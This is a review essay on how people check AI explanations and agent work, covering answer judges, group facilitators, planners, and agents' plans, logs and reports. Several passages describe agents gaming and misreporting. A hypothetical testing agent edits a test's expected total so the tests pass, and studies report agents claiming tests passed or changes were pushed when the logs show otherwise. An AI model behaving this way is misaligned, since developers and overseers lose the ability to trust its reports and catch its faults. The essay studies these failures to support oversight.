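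The judges tended to do worse on answers from more accurate models, mainly because those models' mistakes were harder to catch. A better model still makes fewer mistakes, so users may be better off overall, but they can't rely on its explanations to reveal its remaining mistakes.

Rewriting the reasoning as numbered steps didn't reliably help the judges. On school arithmetic, it lowered their scores for all three models whose answers the researchers rewrote. People had found more errors when an interface separated the steps, but dense paragraphs may hinder models less than people. The judges improved when the rewriting added new information. For maths, the researchers compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out any disagreements, which raised scores by 2.4 to 8.3 points. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful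 ones, which raised scores by 2.6 to 8.6 points.

The judges agreed only moderately with the students, so people might respond differently. Still, as with source links, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they received something beyond the model's argument for its answer.

### How often people check in practice

Participants in these experiments knew their job was to judge the answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what people do when nobody has asked them to judge. They analysed two collections of real conversations with chatbots and found 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to an answer that could be checked. In 28.7 percent of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

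Users sometimes check an answer elsewhere, which the records don't show. On the other hand, the figure leaves out answers that nobody replied to, and it includes replies such as "Are you sure?", where the user only asks the same system again.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots every day, and 67.3 percent agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. How much they trusted chatbots had no detectable correlation with how often they said they checked (0.01). The two studies may both be right, since people might let most answers pass and check only those they plan to act on. But people may also overstate how much they check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which recorded clicks, participants opened a link only about a quarter of the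 time when links were available.

Users also check answers more in some conversations than in others. In a tenth of conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, users questioned about 71 percent or more of the answers. This was more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

Many answers in the records sounded well sourced but gave no link to check. Biswas and Lin found language that invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9 percent of answers, but a web address in only 1.3 percent. The real gap is probably smaller, because the search for such language was wrong about a third of the time in a small sample and the records had lost some of the sources that users saw. For example, only 0.5 percent of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search engine that gives sources with its answers, contained a web address.

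How people work with an answer may show whether they are checking it. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted false information in a chatbot's replies and recorded what people did with the mouse and keyboard. Those who relied on the chatbot least tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the reply and then work more independently. Those who relied on it most kept going back to the reply, which an observer could easily have mistaken for diligence.

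## What can an agent explain when it stands between people, or between a person and another system?

A language model can also work as a go-between. In a meeting, it might summarise the discussion, prompt quieter members, challenge the majority or assign tasks, a role Gao and colleagues called the agent facilitator. It can also stand between a person and another program, translating the person's questions into a form the program can process and putting the program's output into ordinary sentences. A committee member may want to know why the summary left out her point, and someone using a scheduling program may want to know why it can't fit in everything she asked for.

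### Helping a group share what it knows

Researchers often test facilitators with a hidden profile task, in which each member of a group has different information and the group can identify the best option only by combining it. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five each chose a city to host a sporting event. Eldoron was the best choice overall, but the facts each member received favoured Myloria. GPT-4o facilitated 70 of the groups. It posted a message every 90 seconds, encouraged everyone to contribute and kept track of the pros and cons.

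The groups with GPT-4o mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups with no facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of them, compared with 39 percent of groups without a facilitator. Yet only 23 percent chose Eldoron, compared with 31 percent of groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the groups with GPT-4o had just counted the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 percent would have chosen Eldoron, so many groups had the information they needed but didn't use it.

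A newer study, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had better results. In it, 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a university post. The facilitator, GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue for another candidate when the group agreed too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator, compared with 26 of the 46 where GPT-5 wrote to the whole group and 26 of the 46 where it wrote to each member privately.

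The newer task was probably easier. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, which gave the group a reason to compare what they knew. In the earlier study, everyone started with information that favoured the same wrong city. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously for some candidate, so part of the improvement may have come from the facilitator encouraging agreement.

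### What the members could see

After each new message, GPT-5 scored the three kinds of intervention from 0 to 100 for how much they would help, and justified each score in under 50 words. If the highest score was above 70, a separate call to the model wrote a message, which was all the group saw. The prompt told the model not to reveal what kind of intervention it was making, so when it argued for candidate B, it did not say that it was playing devil's advocate.

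Showing members the justification would help less than one might expect, because the required format puts the score first and so makes the justification a post-hoc explanation.

An explanation could also leave out something important. The shared facilitator's prompt listed which member had information on which topics, but not the information itself, and the model was instructed never to mention what was private. Suppose the model asks a quiet member about the candidates' research funding, and she asks why it chose her. It can say that she hadn't spoken for a while. This may be true, but the prompt had also identified her as the person with the funding information, which the model was not allowed to say.

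The developers could investigate further by adding a useful message from the quiet member to the transcript and rerunning the evaluation. If the score for a nudge then usually falls below the threshold, her silence probably mattered. The members can't do this, but they can check a summary. Groups exchanged only 26.5 messages on average, so anyone who doubted that the group had called candidate A's teaching exceptional could scroll up and look.

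Private messages are harder to check because each member sees only her own. One participant disliked that the model "had different responses for every group member". People rated the shared facilitator higher on all eight questions about their experience, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Shared messages are the better choice for a group that wants to know how an agent is influencing its discussion, and in this study they did not reduce accuracy.

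### Hiding who disagreed

Designers sometimes want to hide a message's source from the group. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option, and the seniors believed they could decide whether the junior got a bonus. The junior's instructions favoured a bolder option.

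Every group held one discussion without AI and one with an agent. In half the groups, the agent posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this feature. Lee and colleagues expected it to protect juniors, because nobody could tell which of the agent's arguments came from a person.

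| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Agent's own arguments | Agent's arguments mixed with the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors felt worse when the agent passed on their views than when it made up its own arguments. Interviews suggest this was because seniors often dismissed the agent's messages. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This mattered little to a junior unless the argument was hers, in which case she watched the group ignore it and couldn't say that it came from her. Only 12 juniors used each version of the agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

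In a group like this, the agent can't fully explain itself to everyone. If a senior asks where an argument came from, an honest answer may identify the junior who made it. The junior can compare the posted message with the one she sent, and one junior complained that the agent had conveyed the idea "too formally". Lee and colleagues suggest letting senders preview and approve the wording, which would let them correct distortions before anyone else read it.

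### A vote that members could recount

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes statements that people with different political opinions might all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The group ranked the machine's first statements, criticised the winner and then ranked revised versions.

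In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had some training and was promised a bonus for winning. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The experiment left out the criticism stage, and professional mediators might have done better. In other groups, which used the full procedure, members moved closer to agreement, and the majority's lead over the minority on an issue grew by about eight percentage points. That lead didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions.

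The machine chooses its statements by simulating an election. One model writes many candidate statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, based on the opinion that member wrote. A fixed voting rule then combines the predicted rankings and selects the winner.

Suppose there are two candidate statements. X would lower the voting age for local elections only, and Y would keep it at 18 but improve civics lessons. If the machine predicts that three of the five members prefer X, X wins. But if the prediction is wrong for one of those three, and she actually prefers Y, Y should have won by three votes to two. Members vote only on the statements they receive, so they can't vote for one that the simulated election has eliminated.

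Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, propose showing members the predicted rankings so that they can correct them. This would make the process more transparent, because each member knows her own preferences and anyone could reapply the voting rule to the corrected rankings. It still wouldn't explain how the model wrote the candidate statements. If none of them mentioned a member's main reason for her view, counting the rankings correctly wouldn't add it.

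Tessler, Bakker and colleagues checked whether the machine neglected minorities. They used another model to place each opinion and statement on a scale between the two sides of an issue. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 after members criticised these statements. This is good evidence that the machine doesn't generally side with the majority. But these weights are averages over many groups, so a member can't use them to tell whether the machine treated her own group fairly. The scale also measures only which side a statement leans towards, and a statement can lean the right way while leaving out someone's reasons.

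Checking becomes harder as groups grow, because nobody can compare a statement with a thousand opinions. The 2026 paper suggests dividing a thousand people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time. A member could follow her table's statement through each round of combining to find where her view dropped out. *Habermolt* (2026), another successor, instead proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take so much time. A member would then also need to know whether her representative had stated her view correctly.

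People could also dispute the choice of goal, even with a full record of the votes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises critics' arguments that a system designed to find consensus already reflects a particular idea of what deliberation is for.

### Asking why two goals conflict

When a model acting as facilitator gives a reason for leaving out someone's view, the group has no separate record to check that reason against, as with any model's self-explanation. But when a model reports another program's output, anyone who can see that output can compare it with the report.

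Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, describe a system of this kind for automated planning. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a set of goals. Often it can't achieve them all, and the user has to decide what to give up. The system uses four agents, all running on GPT-4.1-mini, to help the user talk to the planner:

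- The question suggester offers up to three questions the user might want to ask.
- The question translator works out what type of question she has asked and which goals it concerns.
- The goal translator turns a new goal, such as "never bring kids shopping", into a logical formula.
- The explanation translator puts the computed result into ordinary language.

Conventional software does the planning and computes the explanations by looking for conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists if the user drops any one of them. A correction is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. Every correction therefore includes at least one goal from every conflict.

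In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match both take place in the evening. If the parent insists on all three goals, the planner finds no plan, and the exchange might go like this:

| Step | Done by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | Parent | "Why can't I cook dinner and take the kids to their match?" |
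| Identify the type of question | Question translator | Why is the task unsolvable? |
| Find the conflict | Conventional software | {cook dinner, match} |
| Word the reply | Explanation translator | "You can't do both. You'd have to give up one of them." |

The corrections are {cook dinner} and {match}, so giving up either goal is enough. If the parent values the match at 3 points, dinner at 2 and shopping at 1, the best choice is to give up dinner and keep 4 points. The system doesn't have these values, so it can describe the options but can't recommend one.

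The conflict shows which goals clash but not why. If the reply added "because both are in the evening", it would be true, but the model would have supplied that reason itself. In another case the real obstacle might be the number of seats in the car, and a wrong guess about the time would sound just as convincing.

### Where the reply can go wrong

The question translator may misread the question. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions from their user study, and the translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Before answering from a computed result, the system tells the user how it understood her question, so she can notice a mistake. But the model writes this message along with the formal question, so the message could differ from the formal question. It would be safer for ordinary software to generate the message from the formal question using a fixed template.

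Some of the nine errors were more serious than a misunderstanding. The translator sometimes treated a new question as a follow-up and sent it straight to the explanation translator without asking the software to compute anything, so the reply might have no relevant computation behind it. The system doesn't tell the user how it understood a follow-up, so the absence of this message is a clue to the error, but few users would notice. A label showing whether the software had computed a new result would be clearer.

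The explanation translator may also distort the result. In one of the paper's examples, three goals conflict: Alice does basketball training, Alice hangs out with friends, and the parent does the laundry. Any two are possible together, but not all three. A reply that Alice can't both train and see her friends would be wrong, even though both goals are part of a real conflict.

The user can check such a claim by running the planner on only those two goals. If it finds a plan, the reply was wrong. To confirm a reported conflict among n goals, she needs n + 1 runs, which is three for dinner and the match. One run shows that the planner can't achieve all n goals together, and the others show that it can achieve the rest when any one goal is dropped. She doesn't need to test smaller sets, because a plan that achieves several goals also achieves any selection of them.

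This method can't reveal a conflict that the reply left out. The main task in the user study had 224 conflicts, so the model had to select or summarise them to keep its reply readable. Fouilhé and colleagues did not evaluate whether it did this accurately. Users of the conversational interface couldn't see the full list of conflicts. Displaying it beside the reply would let them look for omissions.

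A correctly computed reply can still mislead if the description of the problem is wrong. If the parent could move dinner earlier but the planner's description fixes it in the evening, the planner may report a conflict that the family doesn't have. A mistranslated goal would similarly lead the software to compute conflicts correctly for a goal nobody had. Fouilhé and colleagues switched off the goal translator during the study, so they have no evidence about how often this happens. The planner can't detect either mistake, so the parent has to compare the description with what she knows about the afternoon.

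### What the conversation added

The user study compared this system with a simpler interface in which people chose questions from a fixed list and software inserted the computed results into standard sentences. The 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. They could choose from 19 goals with different point values, and the best possible plan was worth 27 points.

| Measure | Conversation (66 people) | Fixed questions (65 people) |
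|---|---|---|
| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached 27 points | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The two groups' average scores differed by 0.3 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.8, so the study doesn't show that conversation helped people make better plans. People in the conversation group asked half as many questions, but one question could trigger several computations. For instance, "Can I add any other goals?" makes the software test every goal the user has left out. The group's questions led to about 42 computations per person.

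People gave the conversational interface higher average ratings on every question, and significantly higher ones on the two about how helpful the explanations were. Since both interfaces used the same computed conflicts, the preference must come from how people asked questions and read the answers.

In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (correlation 0.33), but there was no such relationship for the fixed questions. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversation helps people who use it more. It may, but people more interested in the task could also have asked more questions and planned more carefully.

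The fixed interface lists all the relevant conflicts or corrections in standard sentences, so no language model can misstate or omit one. The ratings don't capture this advantage. Long lists are tiring to read, but a conversation could offer a short answer with the full list available underneath. The study didn't test that combination, or whether people using the conversation could tell when a reply misreported a conflict.

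## What do agents' plans, logs and reports show about the work they did?

A user who doubts a model's account of a planner's result can check the planner's output. After an agent has spent an hour changing files, the user may have a similar record to check, because the software that runs the agent can log every action. The user may also have the agent's initial plan, any messages it exchanged with other agents, and its final report.

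### Four records of one repair

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice when a customer uses a discount code. The shop's developer assigns one agent to find the cause, one to change the code and one to test the result. Their plan is to reproduce the fault, find its cause, correct it and run the shop's automatic tests. The developer later reads their report: "Fixed the double tax. All tests pass."

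Both sentences are true, but the log shows that the programming agent deleted a line that also added tax to orders paid for with gift cards. With 10 percent tax, a $100 order should cost $110. One test expected this total and failed, because the shop now charged $100. The programming agent had earlier told the testing agent that some expected totals might need updating. The testing agent changed the expected total to $100 and reran the tests, which all passed.

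| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the agents proposed while the developer could still object | Whether they did it |
| Log of actions | Which files they read and changed, which commands they ran, and the results | Why they did these things, and what they should have examined but didn't |
| Messages between agents | What one agent told another | Whether the message was true, and whether it affected the recipient |
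| Final report | What the agents claim to have achieved | Whether the claims are true, and anything the agents didn't mention |

The log would let the developer find the missing tax, but it wouldn't show why the testing agent changed the test. The agent may have concluded that gift-card orders were exempt, acted on the message, or changed the total just to make the test pass. Its reasoning trace might help, but traces can omit what influenced a model. To find out whether the message mattered, she could rerun the testing agent several times from the same point, with and without the message.

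### What the reports left out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares plans, logs and reports from a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions in its session.

This low figure mostly reflects how short the reports were. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims could cover at most four of 59 actions, or about 7 percent. The claim "I corrected the five files that calculate tax" would count as covering only one action. A report can cover few actions and still contain everything the developer needs to know.

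Some individual reports are more worrying. In one, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, the agent said it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no command that would do this. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found support in the log for only 36. These claims were probably harder to confirm than most, because the researchers drew them from those that simple matching by file name or command couldn't settle.

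*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents. The rate of breakdowns fell over time, but agents' inaccurate reports of their own work made up a growing share of them. Because the study identified breakdowns from developers' objections, it couldn't count false reports that nobody noticed.

Plans were also a poor guide to what agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents dropped an average of 27.7 percent of their planned steps. Dropping steps can be reasonable, since an agent that finds the fault in the first file has no reason to search the others. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed its code.

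The paper also argues that when agents depart from their plans, their reports drift back toward the plan. It reduces the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. If shared(A, B) is the length of the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both A and B, then:

divergence = 1 − shared(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

drift = (shared(report, plan) − shared(report, log)) ÷ length of report

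Drift rose with divergence (a correlation of 0.55), but partly because of how the two are defined. Drift can be positive only if the agent drops or reorders a planned step. Otherwise, the log contains the whole plan in order, including any sequence that the report shares with the plan. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that agents make their work sound more orderly than it was.

### What builders mean by transparency

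For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer. The researchers asked participants about their experiences and what transparency meant to them, then grouped the responses into themes.

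Several participants wanted a detailed log. One said it should show what information the agents fetched, which tools they chose and how they interacted. Another wanted to see what information an agent had at every moment, which in the shop would include the message about expected totals. A third suggested showing the agents' messages as a group chat that users could scroll through. Other participants had something different in mind, such as a clear statement of what the system can't do, published code that lets people reproduce the results, or documents for auditors.

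Some thought that ordinary users mainly needed a simple summary that would build their trust. Such a summary can build trust without helping much when someone needs to trace a fault. A shop owner might be happy with "All tests pass", but the developer needs to know that an agent changed one of the tests.

The participant who described the "catch-22" considered transparency essential for long-term trust, but thought businesses first need to be convinced that a system works. Builders therefore have little reason to provide transparency early on, even though customers will want it once they depend on the system. Another participant said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late to record what the agents did.

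Thirteen people at one company are enough to show that builders use the word in different ways, but not to show how common each meaning is. The claim that there is a catch-22 is based largely on one person's view of how businesses behave.

### Better bids without better reasons

An agent's plan may contain reasons as well as steps. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether agents with better reasons make better decisions, using auctions in which the best strategy is known.

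In the sealed version, three agents each submit one bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $30 to an agent and the highest rival bid is $25. If the agent bids $30, it wins, pays $25 and gains $5. Bidding $28 would give the same result, and bidding $24 would lose the item. A lower bid can't reduce the price the agent pays, and if it bids above $30, it might pay more than the item is worth, so the best bid is $30.

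In the ascending version, the price rises in 50-cent steps and each agent decides whether to stay or leave. The last agent remaining wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last agent left. The best strategy is to stay until the price reaches $30. The rule for who wins and what they pay is the same, but the agent's choice is simpler.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, ascending |
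|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models came closer to the best strategy in the ascending auction. The researchers chose these old models because they still made enough mistakes for the format to matter.

In the ascending auction, the right rule is to stay in while the price is below the item's value. The price at which agents left tracked that value equally well whether or not they wrote down this rule.

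The researchers made a fuller comparison in the sealed auction, keeping the format the same and adding different texts to the instructions. Each agent wrote a short plan before bidding, and software searched the plans for relevant phrases. The table shows results with and without each added text.

| Added text | Average distance from the best bid | Plans with the relevant language |
|---|---|---|
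| States that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 → $1.95 | 0% → 0% (repeat this point) |
| Sets out what happens if you win or lose | $3.20 → $1.29 | 33.0% → 32.7% (state the payment rule) |
| Tells the agent to consider the worst case | $3.24 → $3.07 | 2% → 43% (mention the worst case) |
| Tells the agent to think about the other bidders | $3.16 → $3.93 | 27.8% → 42.7% (discuss the other bidders) |

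The agents' plans were a misleading guide to which of these texts improved their bids. Telling agents to consider the worst case made them write about it much more often but had no detectable effect on their bids. The two texts that did improve the bids barely changed how often the plans gave the relevant reasons.

The experiment measures the quality of the agents' behaviour and the quality of their explanations separately. It compares the bids with a known optimum and checks whether the plans include a reason that would justify a good bid. Most work that people give to agents has no known optimum, so readers can easily mistake a more convincing plan for a better decision.

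When a plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. A developer could use such a plan to predict the bid and spot a likely misunderstanding, but not to find out why one of the added texts had helped.

These results come from plans with a median length of 68 words, and the software may have missed reasons that agents worded in unexpected ways. When a language model judged a sample of the plans more flexibly, still only 2.7 percent explained why bidding the item's value was safe. The figure was 45 percent for more capable models, so newer agents may at least state the right reason more often. The two improvements in bids narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for all 20 texts they tried, so the evidence for them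 is also weaker than the table suggests.

### Approving the plan and supervising the steps

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, working on the plan with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested two of these stages. They had 248 people use an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or change each action, do both or do neither. The table compares the 63 people who could do neither with the 60 who could do both.

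| Task | Trusted the plan (neither) | Correct result (neither) | Correct result (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card bill | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Booking flights | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 81% | 6% | 22% |

Between 79 and 94 percent of people trusted each plan, although the share of correct results ranged from 0 to 98 percent. The plan for the currency exchanges put both transactions in one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. The trip plan was sound, but the agent usually then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake nobody could have found by reading the plan.

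Editing and supervision helped most with those two tasks. They made the alarm results worse, mainly because people introduced errors into a plan that was already correct. Across all six tasks, an average of 54 percent of results were correct when people did neither, and 56 percent when they did both. People who did both also found the work more demanding, and took long enough that the researchers paid them for 40 minutes instead of the planned 30. Newer agents make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but their plans still can't show errors that happen after planning.

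Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how often people should check on an agent. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, then:

chance that n steps all succeed = pⁿ

In the researchers' shopping task, the agent had a 0.875 chance of getting each of the eight steps right, so only about 34 percent of runs would be free of errors. When the agent makes a mistake, it has to redo that step and everything after it, so finding the mistake late wastes more time. The researchers used this wasted time to choose when the agent should stop and ask.

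Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They averaged 229 seconds per task with intermediate checks and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late.

The saving would be smaller in practice, because every run in this comparison contained an error. By the researchers' figures, about a third of runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only slow those runs down. If an agent got 99 percent of steps right, 92 percent of eight-step runs would have no errors, and stopping to ask might well take longer overall.

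Users who often receive requests for approval can also get used to them and start approving them without looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity consider this "approval fatigue" a core weakness. The sessions run by Zhou, Roy and colleagues lasted about 15 minutes, which is probably too short for it to develop.

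### Inspecting a finished run

Many people would rather leave an agent to work and check the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this way of working, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent could browse the web, and its interface showed the plan, each action, summaries and screenshots.

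One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer.

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. They may have been right about the process. Looking up both prices and comparing them is a sensible way to calculate the saving, but the answer will be wrong if the agent guesses one of the prices.

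For the third study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant actions and screenshots. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the ordinary one for the rest. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary display and 37 of 48 with the new one.

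This small gain did not come from finding more errors, since the paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display cut the average time to reject a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. However, when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the ordinary one. These two confidence averages come from only 11 judgements each, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

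The green ticks that marked requirements as completed may have contributed to this confidence. They looked like an independent check, but the researchers had added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick.

A log is more helpful when the cause of a problem is outside the model. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that shows an agent's run as a branching diagram and marks errors in red. In the paper's example, an agent investigates an interface design but fails to produce a web page about it. The user can see from the log that the agent finished its research but needs permission to write files before it can save the results.

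The user can also restart the run from an earlier point with new instructions. The shop's developer might do this to test whether a step or message affected the result. As with edits to a reasoning trace, she would need to run each version several times.

### A proof that people can trust without reading it

For some tasks, people can verify the result without knowing how the agents produced it. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents had written the proof in 11 days. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

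Human experts can miss errors in difficult proofs. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took him a year to fix. The agents converted a simplified version of his proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean confirms that each step follows from the ones before it, so nobody needs to read the whole proof to know that it is correct. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* also reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. Another program confirmed that the statement the agents proved matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

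Without that comparison, agents could prove an easier statement and report success. The shop's testing agent did something like this when it changed the expected total, so that all the tests passed but no longer tested the right thing.

Lean, which checks the proof, does not show how the agents found it. Anthropic reports that the agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7 percent of the final proof, excluding routine code, came from those attempts. Lean checks these lines the same way as the rest, so the proof's validity does not depend on how the agents wrote it.

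The agents succeeded after they began using a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform as organising mathematical statements into a tree linked by proofs. The agents used this tree to decide what to prove next. The tree accurately shows which theorems the final result depends on, but not why an agent tried a particular argument or how it found one that worked.

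A valid proof may also do little to help people understand why a theorem is true. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but that it does show how much of mathematics computers could soon check. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace one that people can understand, and published a written guide alongside the proof.

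Few jobs have a goal that can be stated as precisely as Fermat's Last Theorem. The shop's developer could write a rule that every order must include tax exactly once, and use a program to prove that the code follows it. This would have exposed the missing tax on gift-card orders without anyone reading the log. But a proof checker can't determine whether the shop should charge tax on the full price or the discounted one, so she would still have to decide that herself.
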